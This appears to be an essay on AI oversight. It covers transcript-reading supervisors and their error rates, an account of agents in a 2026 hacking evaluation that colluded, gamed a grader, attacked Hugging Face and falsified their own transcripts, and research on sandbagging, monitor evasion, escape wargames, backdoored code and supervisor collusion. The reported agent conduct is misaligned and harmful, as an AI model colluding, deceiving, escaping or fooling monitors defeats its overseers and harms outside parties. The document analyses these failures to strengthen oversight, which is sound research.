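The sandbagging result is harder to interpret. Most of these examples were made by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that decided to sandbag by itself might leave different traces, or fewer. The human labels are also the standard of correctness, so if the reviewers missed a subtle case, a supervisor that caught it would be marked as giving a false positive.

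Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the work. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's original wording so the results would be comparable. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where filters meant to stop hacking interfered with the analysis of hackers' transcripts until OpenAI turned them off. A developer that relies on a supervisor should check that it will read the worst transcripts, since those are most likely to trigger a refusal.

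### One bad transcript in a thousand

A 5% false-positive rate is high when misbehavior is much rarer than that, as it is in most real work. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad, and a supervisor that catches 80% of the bad ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

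Only 1.6% of the flagged transcripts are bad, and one person reading them at ten minutes each would need more than a thousand working days to finish. Another 200 bad transcripts would go unflagged and unread, so a supervisor like this can't guarantee that it catches everything serious. If it stopped an agent every time it raised a flag, it would also interrupt one harmless run in twenty, which is tolerable only where interruptions do little harm.

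Reading flagged transcripts is still a very good way to find out whether a kind of misbehavior happens at all. Someone can read 300 transcripts in 50 hours. If those are chosen at random from the flagged transcripts, the chance of finding at least one case is over 99%, compared with about 26% if they are chosen at random from the whole million.

The developer can also have a second supervisor check the flagged transcripts. If it also catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 640 bad and 2,500 harmless transcripts remain, and one person could read them in 65 working days. This assumes that the two supervisors' mistakes are unrelated. If both flag the same odd but harmless habit, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms. Either way, it will miss another 160 bad transcripts.

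Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors look unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The second use works because a developer that knows the supervisor's error rates can correct for them. If *q* is the share of transcripts flagged, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the true share of bad transcripts is

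*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, *q* is 5.075%, so the formula gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 0.1%, which is correct.

When misbehavior is rare, though, a small error in the false-positive rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose the rate is really 5.1% and the developer believes it is 5%. The formula then gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate of misbehavior. When 10% of transcripts are bad, the same mistake changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. To measure a 5% false-positive rate with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 47,500 harmless transcripts. So I would trust such an estimate for common misbehavior, like overstating how well a task went, but not for something that happens once in a thousand runs.

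### AI readers and the Hugging Face attack

The most ambitious attempt so far to use AI to investigate AI systems followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and used the messages to work out how to fool the grader. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the grader worked.

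Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of further agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered reading the messages and many repeated searches. A developer couldn't spend nearly that much on every routine run.

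About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query.

The AI readers made plain mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often buried the most important findings. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people couldn't have done the investigation at all in the time available.

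More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, which the researchers had review the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behavior sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

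This kind of error is worse than random carelessness because it biases every finding in the same direction. A transcript contains the agent's own reasons for what it did, and a reader that accepts them will describe misbehavior as a sensible response to circumstances. Reading more transcripts doesn't correct this bias. METR reported that different instructions helped somewhat.

The records were also unreliable. The agents mistakenly believed that the grader would read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, they made the record of some action differ from what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The first search for deception found none of these falsifications, and a later search designed to find them still missed the falsified entries of the agent that had started the main message board.

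METR found a good way to check whether it had been given enough of the records. It picked 100 messages at random and had an AI reader search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, the reader identified a likely author for 99. An earlier set of about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, included the agents behind only about 30% of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended with that set, it would have missed most of what happened, however well the AI readers analyzed the transcripts.

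METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled, although it caught no instance of this. It was particularly worried that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another might make the model more inclined to do the same. It also could not rule out subtler falsification, or a few much more serious cases of deception that its searches had missed. OpenAI had limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack, so it didn't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the causes in training that METR's proposed procedure is meant to find.

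### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the incident claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. These guardrails weren't running because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. METR thought the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not assess this. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it.

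Detecting the misbehavior was not enough to stop it. By late May an OpenAI team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorized message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second alarm on July 5 led OpenAI to shut down the compromised system, but the company resumed hacking evaluations on July 7. Its incident responders had not yet understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered, and the next attack began within days.

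So a supervisor that correctly flagged these transcripts in June might still have changed nothing unless its report also made clear how serious the pattern was. Beyond listing alerts, threat assessment requires somebody to connect an odd message in May with a security alarm in June and decide that the combination justifies stopping work.

How soon a supervisor reads the records also matters. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. A supervisor that read each day's transcripts overnight might have caught the attack in progress. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests took action against real people, and how the institute then added monitoring during evaluations, not just afterward.

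### Records that are getting harder to read

All of this depends on transcripts revealing what an agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned that this method lets some misbehavior go unnoticed. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might get worse. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on as it tested new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

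Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, so an agent's summary is a poor substitute for its transcript.

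Reading an agent's written reasoning can make a supervisor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The supervisor was the newer model, so a capability gap is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or the reason for the drop in detection, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

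The result seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier finding that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions, but both could be true. A supervisor who reads the reasoning can catch an agent that writes that it is about to cheat, but a credulous one may accept a respectable justification for cheating, as METR's readers did. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, similarly reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

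A sensible precaution is to have the supervisor judge an agent's actions before seeing its reasoning, and to keep any flag raised at that first stage. In the AISI simulation, this should have kept the share of missed violations at 19% or below. The precaution also produces more false alarms, since some actions look bad until the agent explains them.

Developers also need to keep measuring the detection rate, because they probably won't notice it falling. In the earlier example, suppose the rate drops from 80% to 50% with a new model. The number of flags falls from 50,750 to 50,450, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone who did notice might well conclude that the model was behaving better. A score on MALT wouldn't reveal the drop either, because its transcripts come from models of 2025 or earlier.

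Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, gave a more mixed personal view on the forum LessWrong. He thought people could usually catch current AI systems deliberately doing something bad, but that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is to come.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

Even a supervisor that read every transcript perfectly would learn only what had already happened. Karnofsky also hoped that AI systems could forecast the odds of a catastrophe and update them as evidence came in. A developer could then slow down when the odds rose, before a disaster happened.

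AI systems have become good at forecasting ordinary events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, reported that the best language models had overtaken members of the general public. The models still trailed *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, but the institute projected from the trend that they would catch up around the end of 2026.

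Tests like this often use the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who had said 70% scores 0.09 and one who had said 60% scores 0.16. Over a few hundred questions, such differences show who is better.

Brier scores don't show who is better at forecasting catastrophes. Suppose one AI system puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a month and another puts it at 0.1%. After a month without one, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The gap is about 700 times smaller than in the previous example, although the two forecasts should lead to very different decisions.

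Waiting longer helps surprisingly little. If the true risk is 0.1% a month, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 0.999²⁴, or 97.6%. If it is 1% a month, the chance is 0.99²⁴, or 78.6%. Two quiet years therefore favor the lower estimate by only

0.976 / 0.786 ≈ 1.24 to 1.

After two years without a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would put the probability that the lower one is correct at about 55%. If the higher estimate of 1% a month were correct, the chance of a catastrophe within those two years would have been more than one in five. A catastrophe would favor the higher estimate by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

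Human forecasters have the same problem. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. People can debate his reasons, but they can't check the number against a record of past takeovers, because there isn't one. An AI system that gave a different figure would also have to persuade people by its reasons.

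### Forecasting security breaches instead

Forecasts of less serious but more frequent events are much easier to check. An AI system could estimate the chance that an agent will gain unauthorized access to an outside system in the next month, that a monitor will miss a planted violation, or that a particular evaluation will have to stop early.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a security breach at 5% a month and another at 20%, and breaches occur in 5 of the next 24 months. The evidence favors the second forecaster by about 39 to 1. With the two catastrophe forecasts above, it would take about 34 years without a catastrophe to produce evidence that strong.

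Such forecasts might also have helped at OpenAI. After the alarm on June 27, a supervisor could have read the earlier messages and estimated the chance that agents in the same kind of evaluation would break into another company's systems within a month. A high estimate, with supporting evidence, would have given the staff on call a reason to reconsider letting the evaluation continue. It is unclear whether any current model would have given a high estimate, since the AI readers were so charitable about the attack after it had happened.

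A forecaster's record is accurate only if the developer detects the events being forecast. If somebody had asked whether OpenAI's agents would break into another company by July 15, OpenAI would at first have recorded the answer as no, because it didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20. If a developer discovers only half of its breaches, a forecaster trained on the results will learn to predict about half the real rate.

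Acting on a warning can also make the forecaster's accuracy harder to measure. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a breach and the developer responds by cutting off internet access, the breach probably won't happen and the forecast will look too high. One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one for continuing unchanged and one for taking the precaution, and score only the one that matches what the developer did. The other forecast, which is often the one that justified the precaution, can't be checked.

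Going from breaches to catastrophe takes further steps. A developer could write the risk as

P(catastrophe) = P(escape) × P(no containment, given escape) × P(catastrophe, given no containment).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents escape control in a given year, and a 5% chance that nobody contains them if they do. Experience can improve both estimates. But if the third probability in the calculation could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the yearly risk could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, and a perfect record on breaches wouldn't narrow that range.

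Near misses give some information about the risk of catastrophe. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A supervisor could look for either attitude in later transcripts and raise its estimate if one appeared. However, a forecaster with hidden aims could understate the risk without being caught, because people can check only its estimates about breaches, and it could keep those accurate.

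## How much weaker the supervisor can be, and who settles disputes

Weak supervisors helped in several of the experiments described so far. Small attacker models found prompts that larger models answered badly, and GPT-5.6-Luna made graders harder for the stronger Claude Opus 5 to cheat. Developers planning for future models need to know how fast this help fades as the capability gap grows, and how to settle accusations that people can't check.

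### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which stands for the supervisor, and a *Houdini*, which stands for a supervised model trying to get past it. They rate both with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

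1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the Guard and its opponent have equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of games. It wins about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower, and about 1% if it is rated 800 points lower.

These points measure skill at one game, which can rise faster or slower than general ability. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They had up to 14 models play each game against one another, and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.

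Skill was expected to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise steadily, then level off. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Once a model works out that it should always leave a multiple of five, a smarter model can't play any better.

The other four games resemble oversight more closely. The last column of the table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

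| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Outlast all but one of five villagers without being voted out | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of its assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program from a reviewer | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
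| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in five simulated months | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

Engels and colleagues also extrapolated all four percentages from their fitted lines, assuming that skill never levels off. The strongest model was only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena, so no two players were 400 points apart.

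That assumption matters most for Backdoor Code. To win, a Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests, gave a wrong output on one chosen input and didn't make the Guard suspicious. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Once nearly every Houdini can write a working backdoor, that advantage should stop growing, so the 10% could be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because the backdoors were often obvious to people and real attacks can be spread over many files.

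### Why the rules matter

A Guard with much less general ability than a Houdini can still win if the rules favor it. Suppose the rules give the Guard a head start worth 300 points. A Guard whose general ability is 400 points lower is then effectively only 100 points behind and wins 36% of games. If general ability also counts for only half as much in this game, the 400-point gap shrinks to 200, so the head start puts the Guard 100 points ahead and it wins 64%.

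Developers can choose some of these rules, for example by giving the supervisor more evidence, requiring the supervised model to explain its work, or limiting what that model can do without permission. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight where the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the Houdini does.

The rules can also distort the measurement. In Backdoor Code, the listed winning conditions contain no penalty for false alarms, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would never lose. In Wargames, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated what happened and decided whether the AI had escaped. It reused the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI tried to manipulate in 12% of the games. A model that is good at escaping in this narrator's stories may be bad at escaping from a real computer. Researchers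 had also simply told the models to play the villain.

### A chain of supervisors

Developers might avoid a large gap by crossing it in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. If game skill rises point for point with general ability, the chance of success over *n* equal steps is

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*,

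where *D* is the whole gap and *a* is the Guard's head start over an equally able Houdini.

Suppose the final model is 1,200 points ahead of the first supervisor and the head start is 800 points. Overseeing the final model directly works 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the chance to 58%, three to 75%, and seven, the best number, to 83%. With more than seven steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

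Without a head start, a chain is less likely to succeed than a single step. A Guard 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time in one step. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 24% chance of success, so both succeed 6% of the time.

Karnofsky describes an argument that developers need never face a huge gap between a supervisor and the model it supervises, because they could use a powerful new method with less computing power to get a model of intermediate strength. In 2022 he found this plausible and knew of no clear counterargument. The formula is a partial counterargument, since it implies that intermediate models help only if supervisors have an advantage over models of equal ability, and whether they do will depend on the job.

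The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that has passed inspection becomes a reliable supervisor, but either assumption could be wrong. Transformer compares the process to a game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully could become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. A flaw that the first supervisor misses might make the second more likely to miss it too.

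Even a chain that is likely to succeed once is risky if developers have to repeat it. If each chain has an 83% chance of success, the chance that all four of four chains succeed is about 47%.

### Strong students with weak teachers

A weak model can also act as a teacher, by giving a stronger model examples of how to answer. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

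where *w* is the weak teacher's score, *s* is the strong student's score after learning from it, and *c* is the ceiling, the score the student reaches when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

Burns and colleagues drew attention to this kind of training in 2023, when they found that strong models could be more accurate than the flawed labels they learned from. A strong model may already know how to do the task from its earlier training. The teacher then only has to make clear which task to do, and the model need not copy the teacher's mistakes.

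Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude improve such methods. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was an older Qwen model with half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a set of chat tasks.

Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a sandbox and a different, vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared results on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. In a run without different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still a little under three times as much as the people had.

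The best method partly carried over to other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single trial with a simple way of scoring, so another method might still work at that scale.

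The agents also tried to game the task. In mathematics, one found that the student's most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In a coding task that involved judging whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program against tests and use the results to answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

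A more basic difficulty in applying the 97% to future models is that the experiment depended on having the correct answers. After each idea, a server used them to calculate how much of the gap the agents had recovered, and sent the agents the result. So although the teacher was weak, the experimenters could still tell a good method from a bad one. Developers won't be able to do this on tasks that nobody can grade. They would have to find a method on gradable tasks and hope that it works on the others, and the failure on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is becoming the design of tests that automated researchers can improve on without overfitting.

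### Training a model that is holding back

The Qwen student wasn't trying to hide anything. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports on a harder case, in which Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker supervisor could train a model to stop underperforming on purpose.

One team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers whenever its standing instructions called for them, which it did up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to recover the model's real ability at olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, using ten answers it knew were correct and one of two supervisors, GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The first team knew the second team's training methods in advance and could prepare the model to resist them.

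Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. The model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so its reward rose without its accuracy improving. On the mathematics problems, almost no runs produced real improvement.

Imitation worked better. Training the model to copy GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the model's real performance, though copying Llama's answers recovered only 40% in mathematics. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with Llama as the supervisor.

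The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. Suppose a sandbagging model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 attempts will contain a correct one less than 2% of the time, so training rarely has a correct answer to reward. If imitation raises the rate to 30%, over 99% of batches will contain at least one. The supervisor can therefore be too weak to solve the problems itself, as long as it can get the model to make honest attempts and then prefer good answers to bad ones often enough.

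Training the model to imitate only the ten correct answers recovered 83% to 99% of performance. Reinforcement learning on those answers alone failed because the model's attempts never varied enough. Developers may therefore gain more from paying experts to verify a few difficult answers than from using thousands of examples from a very weak supervisor.

These results depended on the model not knowing when it was in training. When the researchers gave it clues that distinguished training from real use, the share of ability recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, imitation training reduced the sandbagging, but later reinforcement learning partly brought it back because the model learned to answer correctly in training and keep sandbagging in real use.

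The planted sandbagging may also have been shallower than a habit a model develops by itself. Each task was a single short question, whereas an agent working for days on a research project would have many more ways to underperform that look like honest mistakes, such as reading the wrong data file.

### Supervisors that a model can learn to fool

A model can defeat the supervisor it is trained against by finding a weakness, even if it isn't cleverer in general. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many plans for aligning AI fail because they rely on helper models that are as easy to exploit as any other model.

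KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. FAR.AI trained an attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Giving KataGo more time to search didn't solve the problem, as a later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions. This weakens the hope that a supervisor can always make up for its limits by spending longer on each case.

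FAR.AI rates the danger as high when the helper's verdict serves as the training reward, because training then rewards fooling the helper. It rates the danger as low to medium for imitation and auditing. These ratings were subjective, but the results of Ryd and colleagues fit them well. Their model fooled its weak supervisor when the supervisor's approval was the only goal, and did much better when it first had to copy the supervisor's answers.

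The attack on KataGo also depended on practice against KataGo. When FAR.AI used it unchanged on two other Go programs, it won only about 3% of games. This supports keeping some supervisors out of training, provided they differ enough from the ones used in it. Language models may be too similar for this to work. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, training against one monitor made three others about a third less accurate.

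Some alignment researchers reply that a supervisor with weaknesses can still be good enough, because it only has to judge the model's current answers correctly, not every possible answer. When the model finds a trick that fools the supervisor, the trick appears in its answers, people notice and correct the supervisor, and training continues. On this view, a weaker supervisor needs more frequent correction, but training can still succeed.

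A rough calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose people check 200 random answers a day. They will probably miss a trick that appears in one answer in 10,000. But if the trick earns a high reward, training will make it more common. Once it appears in 1% of answers, the people checking have an 87% chance of seeing it on any given day.

But seeing the trick helps people only if they recognize it. If the answer fools them too, they will approve it, and their correction will make the supervisor worse. Training could also spread a trick faster than people can label examples of it. A model that is punished after being rewarded for cheating for several days may learn to hide the cheating better. The reply is therefore weakest for the tasks where people most need help, and strongest for those they can judge with some effort.

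### Accusations that prove themselves

When one AI system accuses another, people have to decide which to believe. Karnofsky expects this to be easy where there is an objective test and possibly very hard elsewhere. The supervisor's jobs differ greatly in how objectively their results can be tested.

| The supervisor's claim | How people can check it | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| This input breaks the program | Run the program on it | How serious the flaw is |
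| This prompt makes the model misbehave | Send the prompt again several times | Whether the reply counts as misbehavior |
| These tasks taught the model to cheat | Retrain without them and compare | Whether a small experiment applies to the full model |
| The model has a hidden aim | Look for more behavior that fits | Almost everything, since innocent explanations may fit too |

Even a weak or dishonest supervisor can be useful for claims at the top of the table, because people don't need to trust it. For claims further down, people rely increasingly on the supervisor's interpretation. At every level, a claim that nothing is wrong is harder to check than a claim that something is.

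People can sometimes turn a claim about a model's motives into one that is easier to check. Karnofsky suggests placing a model in a virtual environment that it could take over completely, although its developers expect it to help other AI systems there. The developers promise to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut it down whatever happens, with no punishment for a takeover. A model that wants control has a reason to take it, and if it does, its motives are no longer in dispute. If it behaves well, people learn less, because it may not believe the promise or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

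Where no such test exists, people need to be very accurate judges, especially if most accusations are false. Suppose 20% of accusations are true and people decide 75% of cases correctly. Out of 100 accusations, they will uphold 15 true ones and 20 false ones, so more than half the models they find guilty will be innocent. They will also clear 5 guilty models.

### Critics, debates and persuasion

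AI critics can help people judge, as McAleese and colleagues found with bugs in code, but a critic presents only one side. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that each model will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach the truth without knowing enough to find it alone.

Engels and colleagues tested this with a language model as judge and three rounds of argument. The judge could not see the article each question was based on. More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions but no better as debaters. If that held for future models, a fairly weak judge might cope with very strong debaters. But each set had only 20 questions, and more capable judges did hardly any better on the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions. Some answers may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are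 true.

Studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) have been cited as evidence that judges can become more accurate when better models are involved. The first two studies used people as judges, but the questions had known answers, so the results don't show how well people would judge a dispute over a model's motives.

Research on persuasion is another reason to worry about human judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practiced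 for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes other experiments with similar results. In large tests from 2025, the number of facts in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored its arguments to the listener, though an earlier study found that tailoring helped considerably.

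If the honest side has more good evidence, a judge who is persuaded by facts should favor it. But a model can mislead people by choosing which facts to give. It might make 30 accurate points about the benefits of a plan and leave out the one fact that makes the plan dangerous. A judge with ten minutes can't check 30 points and may take their number as a sign of honesty.

Developers could therefore limit both sides in a dispute to the same short length and require each to name the one fact that would settle it. Hackenburg and colleagues give some support for a length limit, but they measured how much people changed their views, not whether the new views were correct. A short false argument may still beat a short true one, particularly if the truth takes longer to explain.

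Replacing the human judge with an AI system might not help. METR's AI readers accepted the attackers' excuses too easily, and Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". A model with that weakness may also reward other models for answers that sound right but aren't.

### Few but reliable alarms

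Karnofsky suggests several ways to cope when people can't reliably settle disputes. One is to train some supervisors to raise an alarm only when they are almost certain. People could then act on a single alarm without first understanding the whole argument. He thinks the best candidates are models that developers have good reason to trust, and models much more capable than the ones they supervise.

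In the earlier example of a million transcripts, of which 1,000 were bad, only 1.6% of the supervisor's alarms were real. A stricter supervisor that caught 10% of the bad transcripts but wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000 would raise about 110 alarms, roughly 100 of them real.

A supervisor that misses 90% of bad transcripts may still be acceptable if the model it monitors misbehaves repeatedly. If the model produces 30 bad transcripts and the supervisor has an independent 10% chance of catching each, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one. The method fails against a model that needs to misbehave only once, or that always uses a trick the supervisor can't recognize. It is also hard to confirm that a supervisor has such a low false-positive rate, because doing so would take about 300,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

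Karnofsky would also use a large number of less reliable supervisors and become more cautious as more of them object. Suppose each of ten supervisors catches 60% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If people investigate only when at least four object, they will look at about 94% of the bad transcripts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If about one in 1,000 transcripts is bad, about half of their investigations will find something. These figures assume that the supervisors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic for models with similar training.

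To make the supervisors less alike, developers could penalize some heavily for false alarms and others for missed problems. They could ask some to make the strongest case that a model is deceptive and others simply to say whether it is. People can examine the arguments from the first kind, and use the yes-or-no answers as a check when those arguments are too confusing to judge. Karnofsky also recommends choosing and training human judges to resist persuasion techniques that work equally well for true and false claims.

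He adds that if people are overwhelmed by disputes they can't settle, that would be good evidence that misalignment is a serious problem. It would be weaker evidence than he suggests, because supervisors rewarded for making accusations will often accuse harmless models. A developer could measure this by having the same supervisors examine a model it already trusts. If they accuse that model about as often as the new one, the number of accusations is little evidence that the new one is misaligned.

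## Shared errors, favouritism and collusion

Using many supervisors helps only if they don't all fail on the same case. Suppose ten supervisors review a patch that contains a backdoor, and none of them objects. They may have missed it, excused it because a model like themselves wrote the patch, or kept quiet on purpose. The developer gets the same clean report in all three cases, but each problem needs its own fix.

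A developer can start to tell these failures apart by repeating the review with one thing changed. If the supervisors still approve the patch when they believe an unrelated model wrote it, favouritism probably isn't the reason. If one of them objects once its verdict no longer affects the other model's future, it probably noticed the backdoor the first time. If nothing changes the verdict, the supervisors probably can't recognize the backdoor, although supervisors that were colluding carefully would also give the same answer every time.

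### When supervisors miss the same things

Suppose each of two supervisors misses a share *m* of bad cases, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two supervisors each miss 20% of cases, both miss 4% of cases when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.5. At that correlation, the second supervisor misses 60% of the cases that the first missed.

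Adding more supervisors may not help much. One way to get this correlation is for the supervisors to succeed or fail together on a share *r* of cases and err independently on the rest. The chance that all *k* of them miss a bad case is then

*rm* + (1 − *r*)*m*^*k*.

With the same numbers, two supervisors miss 12%, three miss 10.4%, and no number of supervisors can get below 10%.

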